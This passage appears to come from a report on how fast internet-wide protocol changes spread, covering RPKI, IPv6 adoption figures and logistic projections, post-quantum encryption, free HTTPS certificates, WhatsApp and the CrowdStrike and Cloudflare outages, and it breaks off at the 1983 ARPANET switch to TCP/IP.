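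Several proposals aim to replace this guesswork with commitments. Avramopoulos suggests an insurer that compensates early adopters if too few others follow. If the promise persuades everyone to upgrade, nobody makes a claim. Ye and colleagues propose that each provider quote the price at which it would upgrade. A coordinator then selects the largest group whose members would each earn at least their quote. Under the model's assumptions, no provider can do better by misstating its costs. Both schemes need an institution that operators trust and that can enforce the agreement. Ye and colleagues suggest an international organisation or a group of governments for this role.

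### What successful protocols had in common

Thaler and Aboba compared past protocols that spread with others that did not. They concluded that a protocol's initial success depended most on meeting a real need and being incrementally deployable. Technical quality mattered little, and many successful protocols would fail the IETF's review today. In the 1980s and 1990s, IPv4 competed with Novell's IPX, which was arguably better designed. Many people think IPv4 won mainly because it had freely available code and IPX did not.

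Multicast shows how an upgrade can fail even when it would save resources. It lets a sender transmit one copy of a video, which routers duplicate only where the paths to different viewers divide. Every router between the sender and a viewer has to support it. The routers' owners would have borne much of the cost, while the main benefit would have gone to the applications. Many providers also charged by the amount of data a customer sent, so multicast would have reduced their income. Application developers chose to send a separate copy to each viewer, which uses more capacity but doesn't require the routers' owners to cooperate.

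Thaler and Aboba picked these few cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases cannot show how much each factor matters, but they do fit the economic models well. In a later document for the same standards community, Thaler concludes that the benefits should exceed the costs for each organisation that has to act, not just in total. He warns that wishful thinking can distort the analysis of other people's incentives. A good transition plan should therefore explain why each party would take part, set criteria for moving from one phase to the next, measure progress and set out what happens if the plan fails.

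Thaler also describes Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), an upgrade that failed and then partly recovered. ECN lets a busy router warn senders to slow down by marking packets instead of dropping them. Both ends of the connection and the router must support it. Deployment stalled after the IETF standardised ECN in 2001, because some home routers crashed when they received marked packets, and firewalls began to strip the marks or drop the packets.

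In the late 2000s, the makers of Linux and Windows set their server software to accept ECN whenever the other end requested it. Website owners had to do almost nothing and took on little risk. The new default raised support among the million most popular websites from near zero in 2008 to 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014. But few people had benefited by then, because most phones and computers still did not request ECN by default, and router owners had little reason to mark packets until they did.

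### Securing routes one network at a time

Security upgrades are a good test of the model because engineers have tried to protect the same systems with methods that require different things of early adopters. BGP, the protocol for announcing routes, has no built-in check that an announcement is true. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route for YouTube's addresses (IPinfo, *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, 2026). The announcement spread abroad and drew in YouTube traffic from around the world.

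The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records about who holds which addresses. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names the network allowed to announce that block. Other networks then filter out any announcement that contradicts a published record.

RPKI records are now widely published. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reports that they first covered most IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. In February 2026, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a record, 37.7% had none and 2.0% contradicted one. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) puts coverage at 67.43% on 29 June, and IPinfo put it at 70% in October. These counts use different methods and do not form a single series, but together they suggest that coverage is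 growing.

Filtering lags well behind publishing. APNIC found filtering at only 26.6% of the points it measured worldwide, ranging from 61.3% in the North American registry's region to 13.2% in APNIC's own. It explains that operators publish first because publishing carries little risk and the tools are well established, and that they put off filtering because they fear dropping legitimate traffic.

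That fear is reasonable. *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) attributes the slow uptake of optional security partly to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a warning. Attacks are rare and configuration errors are common, so most failed checks are false alarms. APNIC traces most contradictions in RPKI to records that name the wrong network or the wrong length of address block. An operator that filters will sometimes cut its customers off from a legitimate site because of someone else's mistake. Publishing records also has risks. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how an error in a new record took North Korea's small internet offline.

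Even so, a network can gain a good deal by adopting RPKI before most others do. A network that publishes a record gets protection from every network that already filters, however few others have published. Some of the largest carriers filter, and Kentik finds that, as a result, false routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. A network that filters protects its own customers' traffic to every address block with a record, whether or not its neighbours filter. In the model's terms, s was probably close to zero for the first publishers, when hardly anyone filtered, but it is now clearly positive and the cost is low.

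RPKI also avoids a problem that Ozment and Schechter identified in most schemes for proving who sent a message. Suppose Bob starts checking signatures on his email and receives an unsigned message from Alice. If Alice always signs, the message is a forgery, but if she has never adopted signatures, it may be real. Bob can accept all unsigned mail, including forgeries, or reject it all and lose real messages from everyone who has not adopted signatures. In RPKI, a published ROA shows other networks that the holder of the addresses it covers has adopted the system. Networks can therefore reject routes that contradict a ROA and still accept the 38% of routes that have none.

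A few organizations often control these decisions. China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to Kentik, after the national registry began publishing records for the country's main providers. One record for China Mobile's main network grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Progress elsewhere is less even, and *ru-RPKI-ready* reports that some important address holders still face significant barriers. Growth is typically steadier than it was in China. The number of networks named in records rose by 11% in 2025, to 52,661, according to a count on the RIPE mailing list.

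### Why BGPsec and DNSSEC did not follow

RPKI checks only which network a route originates from, so an attacker can still announce a false path with the right origin. BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, closes this gap by having each network sign the route before passing it on. Hardly any operator uses it. One network that does not take part breaks the chain of signatures, so a lone adopter pays for new software and extra processing and gets no security in return. If a tenth of networks adopted BGPsec at random, only about one in 10,000 four-network paths would support it from end to end. Neighbours could do better by adopting together, but they would still protect only the routes between them.

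Avramopoulos similarly argues that adopting S-BGP, an earlier design, is costly and brings no security benefit until others join, after which the benefits grow quickly. ASPA, which uses signed lists of upstream providers, requires less of the networks in between. Its low adoption is not yet a fair test of whether operators will use it, because publishing these lists became easy in Europe only in 2025 and in North America by January 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

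DNSSEC, which protects DNS answers from forgery, has spread further than BGPsec but much less evenly than RPKI. The operator of each level of the directory signs the key of the level below. A resolver that has the root's key can then check the key for ".com", use that to check the bakery's key, and use the bakery's key to check its address. Signing helps the bakery only if its customers' resolvers check signatures, and checking helps only with names whose owners sign. Ozment and Schechter compare the two groups to video rental shops and owners of video recorders, who needed each other.

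In 2006 they expected government requirements, subsidised software and features bundled with DNSSEC to get it widely adopted among those who would benefit, though they were unsure how quickly. Twenty years later, the root and most top-level domains are signed, but most individual names are not. One obstacle they described was that attackers had easier targets than DNS, so few owners felt an urgent need to protect it. HTTPS, the web's own encryption, has since weakened the case for DNSSEC further. If a forged DNS answer sends the phone to an impostor, the impostor usually cannot produce the bakery's certificate, so the browser warns the customer. The bakery can get that protection by setting up HTTPS on its own server, without waiting for resolvers to check DNSSEC signatures.

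## What does the IPv6 record show about the speed of change?

Engineers knew by 1990 that the internet was running out of addresses, and the IETF chose a successor to IPv4 in 1994. Huston recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025) that nobody at the time could imagine the move taking more than five years. It has taken more than thirty, and roughly half of users still have only IPv4. Few replacements are documented in such detail, so IPv6 is a natural starting point for estimating how quickly the internet's shared protocols can change.

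### Why networks run both versions

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1990 the internet was small but doubled in size every year, and at that rate its medium-sized address blocks would have run out in 1994. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), a history by Huston, describes how engineers delayed the shortage. They let registries hand out blocks of many sizes instead of a few fixed ones, which wasted fewer addresses, and networks began to share addresses through translators. These measures postponed the shortage from two years away to the following decade.

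IPv6 was meant to be the lasting solution. Its addresses are 128 bits long, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion addresses. The designers kept other changes to a minimum, but the longer address alone broke compatibility with IPv4. Each address field in an IPv4 packet holds exactly 32 bits, so a phone that supports only IPv4 cannot put the address of an IPv6-only server in its packets.

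The IETF therefore expected the move to happen in two steps. Every network and computer would first add IPv6 while keeping IPv4, an arrangement called dual stack, and then everyone would switch IPv4 off. Most of the cost comes in the first step and most of the saving in the second. A provider whose customers all have IPv6 still has to supply IPv4 in some form, because the bakery's website may not have added IPv6. Under the adoption threshold model, nobody has a reason to go first if the benefit arrives only after everyone else has acted.

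### How networks stretched the old addresses

Meanwhile, address translation kept IPv4 usable by letting devices share public addresses. A home router uses port numbers to tell its devices' connections apart. These numbers are 16 bits long, so one public address has 65,536 of them, and the router can reuse a port once a connection ends. Internet providers later installed larger translators that let many households share an address. Hosting companies can also put many websites behind one address, because browsers now name the requested site when they open an encrypted connection. Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, estimates that more than 30 billion devices now use about 3 billion public addresses.

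Translation equipment is expensive, and two devices behind different translators have trouble connecting directly to each other. But Huston notes that applications that cannot work behind translators have fallen out of use, so most people never notice what they are missing.

A network that needs more addresses can also buy them. According to Huston, about 33 million IPv4 addresses were transferred through the registries in 2025. At one large broker, the price rose from under $10 per address before 2016 to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021, then fell to an average of $22 by January 2026. If ten devices share a $22 address, the one-time cost is $2.20 per device.

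According to Huston, the fall happened because Amazon and other large buyers had bought what they needed and because IPv6 had reduced demand for IPv4 addresses. A phone that supports both versions usually tries IPv6 first, so it makes less use of its provider's shared IPv4 addresses. The address market therefore partly offsets the network effect, because networks that adopt IPv6 leave more cheap IPv4 addresses for those that do not.

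### What does 50% measure?

For most of this period, Google has published the share of its users who connect over IPv6. York (2014), in *Google's IPv6 Traffic Hits 5% Globally, 28% in Belgium*, reported that the share passed 5% on 2 December 2014. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reported that it first exceeded half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%.

APNIC gets a lower figure from a different method. As Huston explains in *How We Measure* (2025), it shows 25 to 30 million online advertisements a day that ask the viewer's browser to fetch a small item available only over IPv6. It then weights each country's result by its number of internet users. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) says the two organisations' figures for individual countries generally agree, so the weighting probably explains most of the gap. In a comment on that article, Jordi Palet adds that Google's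 statistics leave out China.

The Cloudflare share quoted in ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* measures traffic on Cloudflare's own network. Figures from internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another, are much lower. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, cites the exchange in Seattle and attributes Google's figure to "us humans looking at youtube". Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2026), in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, found a similar gap in Amsterdam.

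| Measurement | IPv6 share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 28 March 2026 | 50.1% | Users reaching Google's services |
| APNIC, April 2026 | 42% | Users able to fetch an IPv6-only item, weighted by country |
| Cloudflare, spring 2026 | 40.1% | Traffic on Cloudflare's network |
| Seattle exchange, April 2026 | About 10% | Data crossing one exchange |
| Amsterdam exchange, June 2026 | 8% | Data crossing one exchange |

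Traffic measured at the exchanges probably understates IPv6 use. Google and other large content companies, which adopted IPv6 early, keep copies of popular videos inside consumer networks. As Palet points out, a video may cross an exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers from the local copy. Google's figure is biased upward, because it covers only a company that has already upgraded.

These numbers don't show whether people could manage without IPv4. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann tested this more directly by loading the 100,000 most popular websites in an automated browser. Of the roughly 82,000 that loaded, 58% had no IPv6. Another 30% had it but relied on some image, script or other component available only over IPv4. Only 12% worked completely over IPv6. However, adding IPv6 to just 500 widely used components would make more than a quarter of the partly upgraded sites work completely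 over IPv6.

### Why is India at 72% and Spain at 10%?

The worldwide averages hide large differences between countries. Ford puts adoption at 73% in France, 72% in India and 65% in Saudi Arabia, but 17% in Italy, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. Brazil passed 60% on 28 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

A shortage of IPv4 addresses explains some of this. By Huston's count, India has 0.03 addresses per person and the United States has 4.67. But France has 1.26 and Spain only 0.68, so scarcity alone would put Spain ahead of France. Bangladesh and Nepal were also still far behind India in 2022, when Huston asked Nagaraj, an executive at the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, about the gap. Nagaraj attributed it to Jio.

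Jio began planning for IPv6 in 2011. It built a 4G network from nothing, so it avoided a cost that had held back older operators. In the APNIC podcast interview *Taking IPv6 by the horns* (2022), Huston explains that makers of 3G equipment charged separately for each protocol, so running both IPv4 and IPv6 cost twice as much. 4G removed that charge. Jio also made IPv6 support a condition of purchase. Suppliers that lacked it had to commit to a timetable for adding it, and Jio supported them through a transition of six months to a year.

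Reliance Jio tested its network on more than 30,000 employees for nine months and launched it commercially in September 2016. It gained 50 million subscribers in under three months. India's IPv6 share rose from 1% to 16% during 2016, as APNIC's *Reliance Jio boosts India past 20% IPv6 capability* (2017) records, and almost 90% of Jio's 4G customers were using IPv6. By May 2018 Jio had about 237 million IPv6 users, the most of any provider in the world, according to APNIC's *What drives IPv6 deployment* (2018).

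These customers got IPv6 without choosing it, because it came with Jio's cheap mobile data. Huston estimated in the podcast that mobile data cost ten times as much per gigabyte in the United States. Jio's customers also had a use for IPv6, because Google, Facebook and Akamai, a company that delivers other firms' content, already supported it and supplied about 80% of Jio's traffic. Jio's private benefit from IPv6 was large because it had only about 20 million IPv4 addresses for nearly 500 million customers.

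*Indian IPv6 deployment* (2020) reports that rival mobile operators Airtel and Vodafone Idea then greatly expanded their own IPv6 networks, but few fixed-line providers did. Even Jio could not move all its devices and customers to IPv6. Reliance Jio's *Harnessing the power of IPv6* reports that about 24% of the phone chipsets the company tested failed a compatibility check for the built-in translator that lets older apps run on an IPv6-only network. Business customers were the slowest to adopt IPv6, which Jio attributed more to their mindset and priorities than to technology.

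One company moved a large share of a very large country to IPv6 in about a year, after five years of preparation. An established operator would also have had to migrate old equipment and existing customers.

### When might IPv6 reach 90%?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the holdouts remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

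p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p is the share of users at time t, t₀ is the date when the share reaches half, and r sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(t − t₀)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, and it rises by r every year, so any two readings determine the curve.

The share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 rose from 5% on 2 December 2014 to 50.1% on 28 March 2026, 11.32 years later. The log-odds rose from ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 to ln(0.501/0.499) = 0.004, so the logistic growth rate r is 2.948 / 11.32, or 0.260 a year. A share of 90% has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, which is 2.193 higher than the March 2026 value. If r stays at 0.260 a year, the share would take another 8.4 years to reach 90%, in the second half of 2034.

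Projecting from the last year's pace gives a later date. ThreatCluster puts Google's IPv6 share at 46.33% a year before the crossing, and Ford gives an earlier peak of 49.56% on 21 June 2025. The table shows the same calculation from each starting point.

| Readings used | r per year | Years from March 2026 to 90% | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (December 2014) to 50.1% | 0.260 | 8.4 | 2034 |
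| 46.33% (a year earlier) to 50.1% | 0.151 | 14.5 | 2040 |
| 49.56% (June 2025) to 50.1% | 0.028 | 78 | 2104 |

The 2104 date comes from real readings but is not a serious estimate. It shows how much the projection depends on which two days one picks. A commenter in the forum thread *Google Hits 50% IPv6* noticed that Google's IPv6 share peaks on Saturdays, perhaps because offices have less IPv6 than homes and phones. Both 21 June 2025 and 28 March 2026 were Saturdays. If the 46.33% reading is from exactly a year before the crossing, it fell on a Friday, so part of the growth since then comes from comparing a Friday with a Saturday.

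The logistic curve itself is also doubtful. It is steepest at the halfway point, where an r of 0.260 implies a gain of 6.5 percentage points a year. Google's share rose by only 3.8 points in the last year, including the Friday effect. A straight line may fit better. APNIC drew one through its own figures for 2020 to 2024 and projected complete adoption in late 2045, but warned that this assumes tomorrow will be much like today.

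All of these dates also depend on holdouts eventually adopting IPv6. The US share stayed flat from mid-2019 until at least late 2024, far below complete adoption. If the worldwide share plateaued too, it would never reach 90%, while a few more operators like Jio could bring that date forward by years. The 2034 and 2040 dates are useful for describing the past pace, but they are not forecasts.

### Sorting the causes of delay

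Some of the delay was technical. Early users often had a computer that supported IPv6 on a network that did not, so engineers wrapped IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. Firewalls could not handle these packets properly, and connections failed 20% to 30% of the time with one such scheme, 6to4, and about 40% of the time with another, Teredo. According to APNIC, the failures damaged IPv6's reputation. Some faults remain. By Huston's measurements, when a sender has to split IPv6 packets that are too large for a link, the pieces fail to arrive for 76% of users in China and 20% in Japan, but only 1% in India.

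Cost also slowed adoption. Besides the double charge for 3G, operators had to train staff and maintain two networks when growth was already taking up most of their money and attention. Operators that had invested heavily in IPv4 wanted to earn a return before replacing equipment, and IPv6 spread on mobile networks mainly when 4G gave operators a reason to buy new equipment anyway. APNIC's measure of IPv6 adoption rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% in early 2018.

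The lack of private benefit probably explains more of the delay than any of these. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and address translation kept postponing the shortage it protected against. Old equipment doesn't easily explain the American plateau, since people must have replaced most of their phones and many of their home routers over those five years.

Even a small task can be enough to stop an upgrade when the customer gains nothing from it. In 2016 Amazon added IPv6 to two of its cloud services, CloudFront, which delivers web content, and S3, which stores files. CloudFront turned it on automatically, while S3 customers had to change the web addresses they used. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann found that 71% of the CloudFront names they examined are now ready for IPv6, compared with 0.4% for S3. The two services may have different customers, but the researchers also compared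 about 2,400 organisations that used both Amazon and Cloudflare, and the same organisation typically had more IPv6 on Cloudflare.

Much of the recent growth in IPv6 support among websites also comes from hosting companies' defaults, so many site owners never made a decision about IPv6 themselves. In August 2026, 54.27% of 5.3 million website hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6, up from 41.35% in January 2022, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*.

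The private benefit of adopting IPv6 can also appear late. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that large clusters of computers for AI can use up the IPv4 addresses reserved for private networks before they run out of computing power or electricity. In November 2026, Google began offering a preview in which such clusters run on IPv6 alone and use a translator to reach IPv4-only services. An operator short of private IPv4 addresses benefits from IPv6 whether or not other networks adopt it.

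### How far does the IPv6 record apply to other changes?

IPv6 is an extreme case because it changes the layer that every router on a path has to read, and because it had a substitute, address translation, that was good enough for most purposes and that each network could install on its own. Its thirty-year delay is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a change could happen if it needed only two companies to cooperate, or if it solved a problem people could not otherwise avoid.

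IPv6 is not an isolated case, though. BGPsec has not spread either, even though it had no equally good substitute, so the lack of a substitute does not by itself make a replacement fast.

Government pressure speeds up IPv6 adoption, but not dramatically. China has promoted IPv6 through national plans, and 宫 (2026), in the Xinhua state news agency article *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, reports that the share of Chinese internet users active on IPv6 rose from 49.11% to 77.38% during the five-year plan that ended in 2025. That is less than six percentage points a year, even though the Chinese government has unusual power over the country's networks. IPv6 carried only 34.55% of China's internet traffic in June 2026, because fixed lines carry most of the data and have moved to IPv6 much less than mobile networks have.

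Butterworth (2026), in *IPv4 flag day*, compared switching off IPv4 with ending analogue television, during a debate among North American operators about setting a date for the switch-off. The television change had a legal deadline, funding, a body to carry it out and broadcasters who wanted the extra channels that digital television made possible. Butterworth doubted that IPv6 could offer established operators a comparable reward.

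In the early 1990s, engineers faced both an address shortage and routers with only enough memory for another 12 to 18 months of growth. They abandoned fixed address block sizes and, by APNIC's account, quickly modified BGP and the other routing protocols to match. This change affected the whole internet, and it happened fast because the alternative was failure within about two years. But the internet was much smaller then, with far fewer owners to persuade, so the episode cannot show whether the same urgency would change today's networks as quickly.

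## Which changes have spread across the internet quickly, and why?

Post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, rose from 32% to 57% of requests to Cloudflare's network between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). IPv6's share fell from 31% to 30% over the same period. Faulty middleboxes had delayed the new encryption too, but far fewer people had to decide to adopt it.

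### Post-quantum encryption

When the phone connects to the bakery's website, the two have to agree on a secret key even though strangers may be listening. Until recently, almost all browsers and servers used a method called X25519. Each side sends the other a 32-byte number and combines the number it receives with its own secret. An eavesdropper with an ordinary computer cannot work out the key, but one with a powerful enough quantum computer could. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that it was risky to wait for such a machine to exist because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later.

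The new method combines X25519 with ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST finalised in August 2024. An attacker would have to break both. The browser offers the combination in its opening message, and a server that does not support it can continue with X25519 alone. Browser makers and server operators could therefore each start without waiting for the other.

The obstacle was that the browser's number in the key exchange grew from 32 bytes to 1,216, which pushed the opening message past the limit of a single packet. TLS had always allowed this, but some middleboxes and servers were built as if it would never happen. Google ran its first experiment in July 2016. In a larger trial with Cloudflare in 2018, connections broke for a small but significant fraction of users. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would probably have expanded its use of the new key exchange about five years earlier without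 these faults.

The delay had some value. SIKE, one of the two methods in the 2018 trial, had very small keys, but researchers broke it completely in 2022.

Google contacted the makers of incompatible products, then turned the new encryption on for 10% of Chrome's desktop users in November 2023 and for the rest in March 2024. Firefox on desktop and Chrome on Android followed in November 2024, and Apple in autumn 2025. Cloudflare had already enabled it for nearly all its customers' sites in October 2022, and Google had enabled it for most of its own servers in 2023.

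Under 3% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption at the start of 2024, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). The share passed half in the last week of October 2025, about 19 months after Chrome made it the default on desktop. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that it had reached 73% of human connections by December 2026. The logistic formula used for IPv6 gives a growth rate r of about 1.5 a year between 3% and 73%, nearly six times IPv6's 0.26, though the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things.

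About half a dozen organisations were responsible for most of the change: Google, Mozilla and Apple at one end of the connection, and Cloudflare and a few other large hosts at the other. Their users only had to accept updates. But the 19 months don't include a long period of preparation. Counting from Google's first experiment, the change took more than nine years to reach half.

Progress was much slower on the servers that Cloudflare's customers run themselves. If Cloudflare has no stored copy of a page, it fetches one from the customer's server over a separate connection. *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, reports that the share of these servers supporting the new method has risen from 0.5% in 2023 to 12.8% now. Thousands of operators have to update those servers or the equipment in front of them. Support began to grow in 2025, when OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library,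 turned the method on by default.

### Why certificates are taking longer

The new key exchange keeps the traffic secret, while the bakery's certificate proves that the phone is connected to the bakery. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a website's name, signs the certificate. A powerful quantum computer could forge that signature, so certificates also need signatures based on new mathematics.

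Switching website certificates to post-quantum signatures involves many more organisations. Certificate authorities need new signing hardware, auditors have to examine it, an industry forum has to approve the new signatures, and browser makers have to decide which authorities to trust. Most website owners then need two certificates, one for new browsers and one for old. *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2026) found no post-quantum certificates in use on the public web in May 2026.

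Size is also a problem for the new signatures. Swapping them in without other changes would push the opening exchange past 10 kilobytes and break about 5% of connections, according to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026). Browser makers found much lower failure rates unacceptable when they introduced TLS 1.3.

Google, Cloudflare and others are therefore developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which let one signature cover a large batch of certificates. The authority computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each certificate. It hashes these together in pairs, repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, and signs only that one. To prove that its certificate belongs to the batch, the bakery's server sends the neighbouring hash from each level. The browser uses these to recompute the final hash and checks it against the signed one, which it can receive in advance. A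 batch of a million certificates has about 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes up about 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a cautious schedule. In the current tests with Cloudflare, an ordinary certificate backs up every new one. Google plans to invite a few experienced organisations to help start the public system in early 2027 and to open it to more authorities in the third quarter. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the certificates by the end of March 2027 and has applied to four root programs, through which makers of browsers and operating systems choose the authorities they trust (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, has a contract worth more than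 €1 million to build its own version by the end of 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026).

A few companies can still speed up a change by setting deadlines. Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authority keys of an older type, P-256, on 15 March 2027 (Stephanie, 2026, *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul*). Cloudflare has moved its own deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027 because AI-accelerated research has made the change more urgent (Cloudflare, 2026).

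Even after a site gets a new certificate, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old one for as long as browsers accept the old kind. Much of the benefit therefore comes only when browsers stop accepting old certificates from sites that have new ones. Similarly, networks get the full saving from IPv6 only when they turn off IPv4.

The difference in speed came partly from the number of organisations involved and partly from urgency. An attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later, but cannot impersonate a website retroactively. Website owners therefore had less reason to hurry with certificates than browser makers had with key exchange.

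### How free certificates spread HTTPS

Ordinary certificates also spread slowly at first. For years, the owner of a small website usually had to pay for one, install it by hand and remember to replace it before it expired. Cloudflare (2026) says it began offering free certificates in 2014. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, offering anyone free certificates and software to install and renew them.

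A program on the bakery's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate and receives a random value. It places the value at an agreed address on the bakery's website, and Let's Encrypt fetches it. This shows that whoever made the request controls the site, so Let's Encrypt issues a certificate, originally valid for 90 days. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires, and nobody at the bakery has to do anything.

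A new certificate authority normally waits years for browser makers to trust it and for people to install updated browsers. Let's Encrypt avoided this by having IdenTrust, an established authority, vouch for it with its own signature, so most existing browsers accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates from the start.

When Let's Encrypt opened, less than 40% of page loads in Firefox used HTTPS. The share reached 58% after 19 months and 81% by February 2020. In mid-2026, 98.6% of human requests to Cloudflare's network were encrypted, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The Cloudflare figure counts requests to one company's network, so it isn't directly comparable with the Firefox figures, which count page loads. Counting websites gives a different percentage again.

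It is hard to say how much of this growth came from free certificates. Browser makers required encryption for HTTP/2, Google's search engine gave encrypted sites a small advantage, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". Large hosting companies also turned HTTPS on for all their customers at once.

Automation cut the cost c in the adoption threshold to almost nothing, and browser makers' warnings raised s, the benefit of acting alone. HTTPS could therefore spread quickly even though millions of website owners, or their hosting companies, had to adopt it.

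### An overlay with a billion users

WhatsApp, a messaging service that started in 2009, grew even faster without changing the network it ran on. It competed with the text messages that mobile carriers sold, but the carriers did not have to install anything for it to work.

By February 2014 WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users and a staff of about 55. Two years later it had a billion users. The app was useful even when few people had it, because two friends who installed it could immediately stop paying for texts to each other. It also searched the phone's address book for existing users, so new users did not have to find their friends one by one.

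WhatsApp could also change its own protocol quickly. Between November 2014 and April 2016, it used mostly app updates to give more than a billion people end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading their messages. Email users have had software for end-to-end encryption since 1991, but few use it, partly because the sender and recipient may have different email programs and both have to set up keys.

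An overlay still depends on the networks below it. In December 2015 a Brazilian judge ordered the country's carriers to block WhatsApp for 48 hours, and the service stopped working for most users there until another judge lifted the order about 12 hours later.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The security company CrowdStrike accidentally gave one of the clearest measurements of how fast a control point can act. Its customers install the Falcon sensor, a program for detecting intruders, on their computers. CrowdStrike can send the sensor small files describing new kinds of attack without updating the program itself.

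At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file. When CrowdStrike's sensor loaded the file, the sensor tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* puts that at under 1% of all Windows devices. The crashes disrupted services at airlines, hospitals and other organisations.

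The file reached an average of about 109,000 machines a minute over the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw it. The rate may have been much higher at first, because distribution may have needed less time than that. Machines that were switched off or offline did not receive the file.

Repair was far slower. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but many others kept crashing before they could download a correction. Staff often had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again on 29 July, ten days after the release.

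### What limits a control point

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages. It installed each version on its own computers, then offered it to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply these stages to the small detection files, which it designed for quick responses to new attacks. The automated check that should have caught the error had a bug.

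Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a mistake but slows the rollout somewhat. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and paused, the file would have crashed about 85,000. After the failure, CrowdStrike promised to release detection files gradually, test that it could reverse them, and give customers more control over when the files arrive.

Code signing makes it hard for an outsider to send false updates. The manufacturer attaches a digital signature to an update, and the device refuses any update without a valid one. But a valid signature does not show that an update is safe. A signature on CrowdStrike's file would only have confirmed that it came from CrowdStrike. An intruder who gained access to a manufacturer's signing system could also produce valid signatures.

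Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if the machine can still run and receive instructions. Cloudflare's system for choosing encryption on connections to its customers' servers is a good example of how to make successful rollback likely. As Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit describe it, the system first tests which methods a server supports, using separate connections that carry no customer traffic. It then changes a small share of the real connections and reverses the change if the server requests retries more often than before. A bad choice during this phase should cause only a slight delay. The system changes the preference for about 9,000 domains a day, a much slower pace than CrowdStrike's, and most of their owners do not have to configure anything.

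Engineers can also bypass these limits when they are in a hurry. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a defence against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a separate system that updated all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. This exposed an old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic on Cloudflare's network returned errors for around 25 minutes.

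Cloudflare serves nearly 20% of all websites, according to Westerbaan, so a single decision there can affect a large part of the web. The company was already reviewing its instant update system because of a longer failure on 18 November. Anyone the company authorizes to use such a system, including an AI, can make changes instantly.

### The 1983 switch to TCP/IP

The ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense, switched rapidly to the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, in the early 1980s. Its earlier protocol, NCP, could connect computers only within the ARPANET. TCP/IP could connect computers across many networks, but it was incompatible with NCP.

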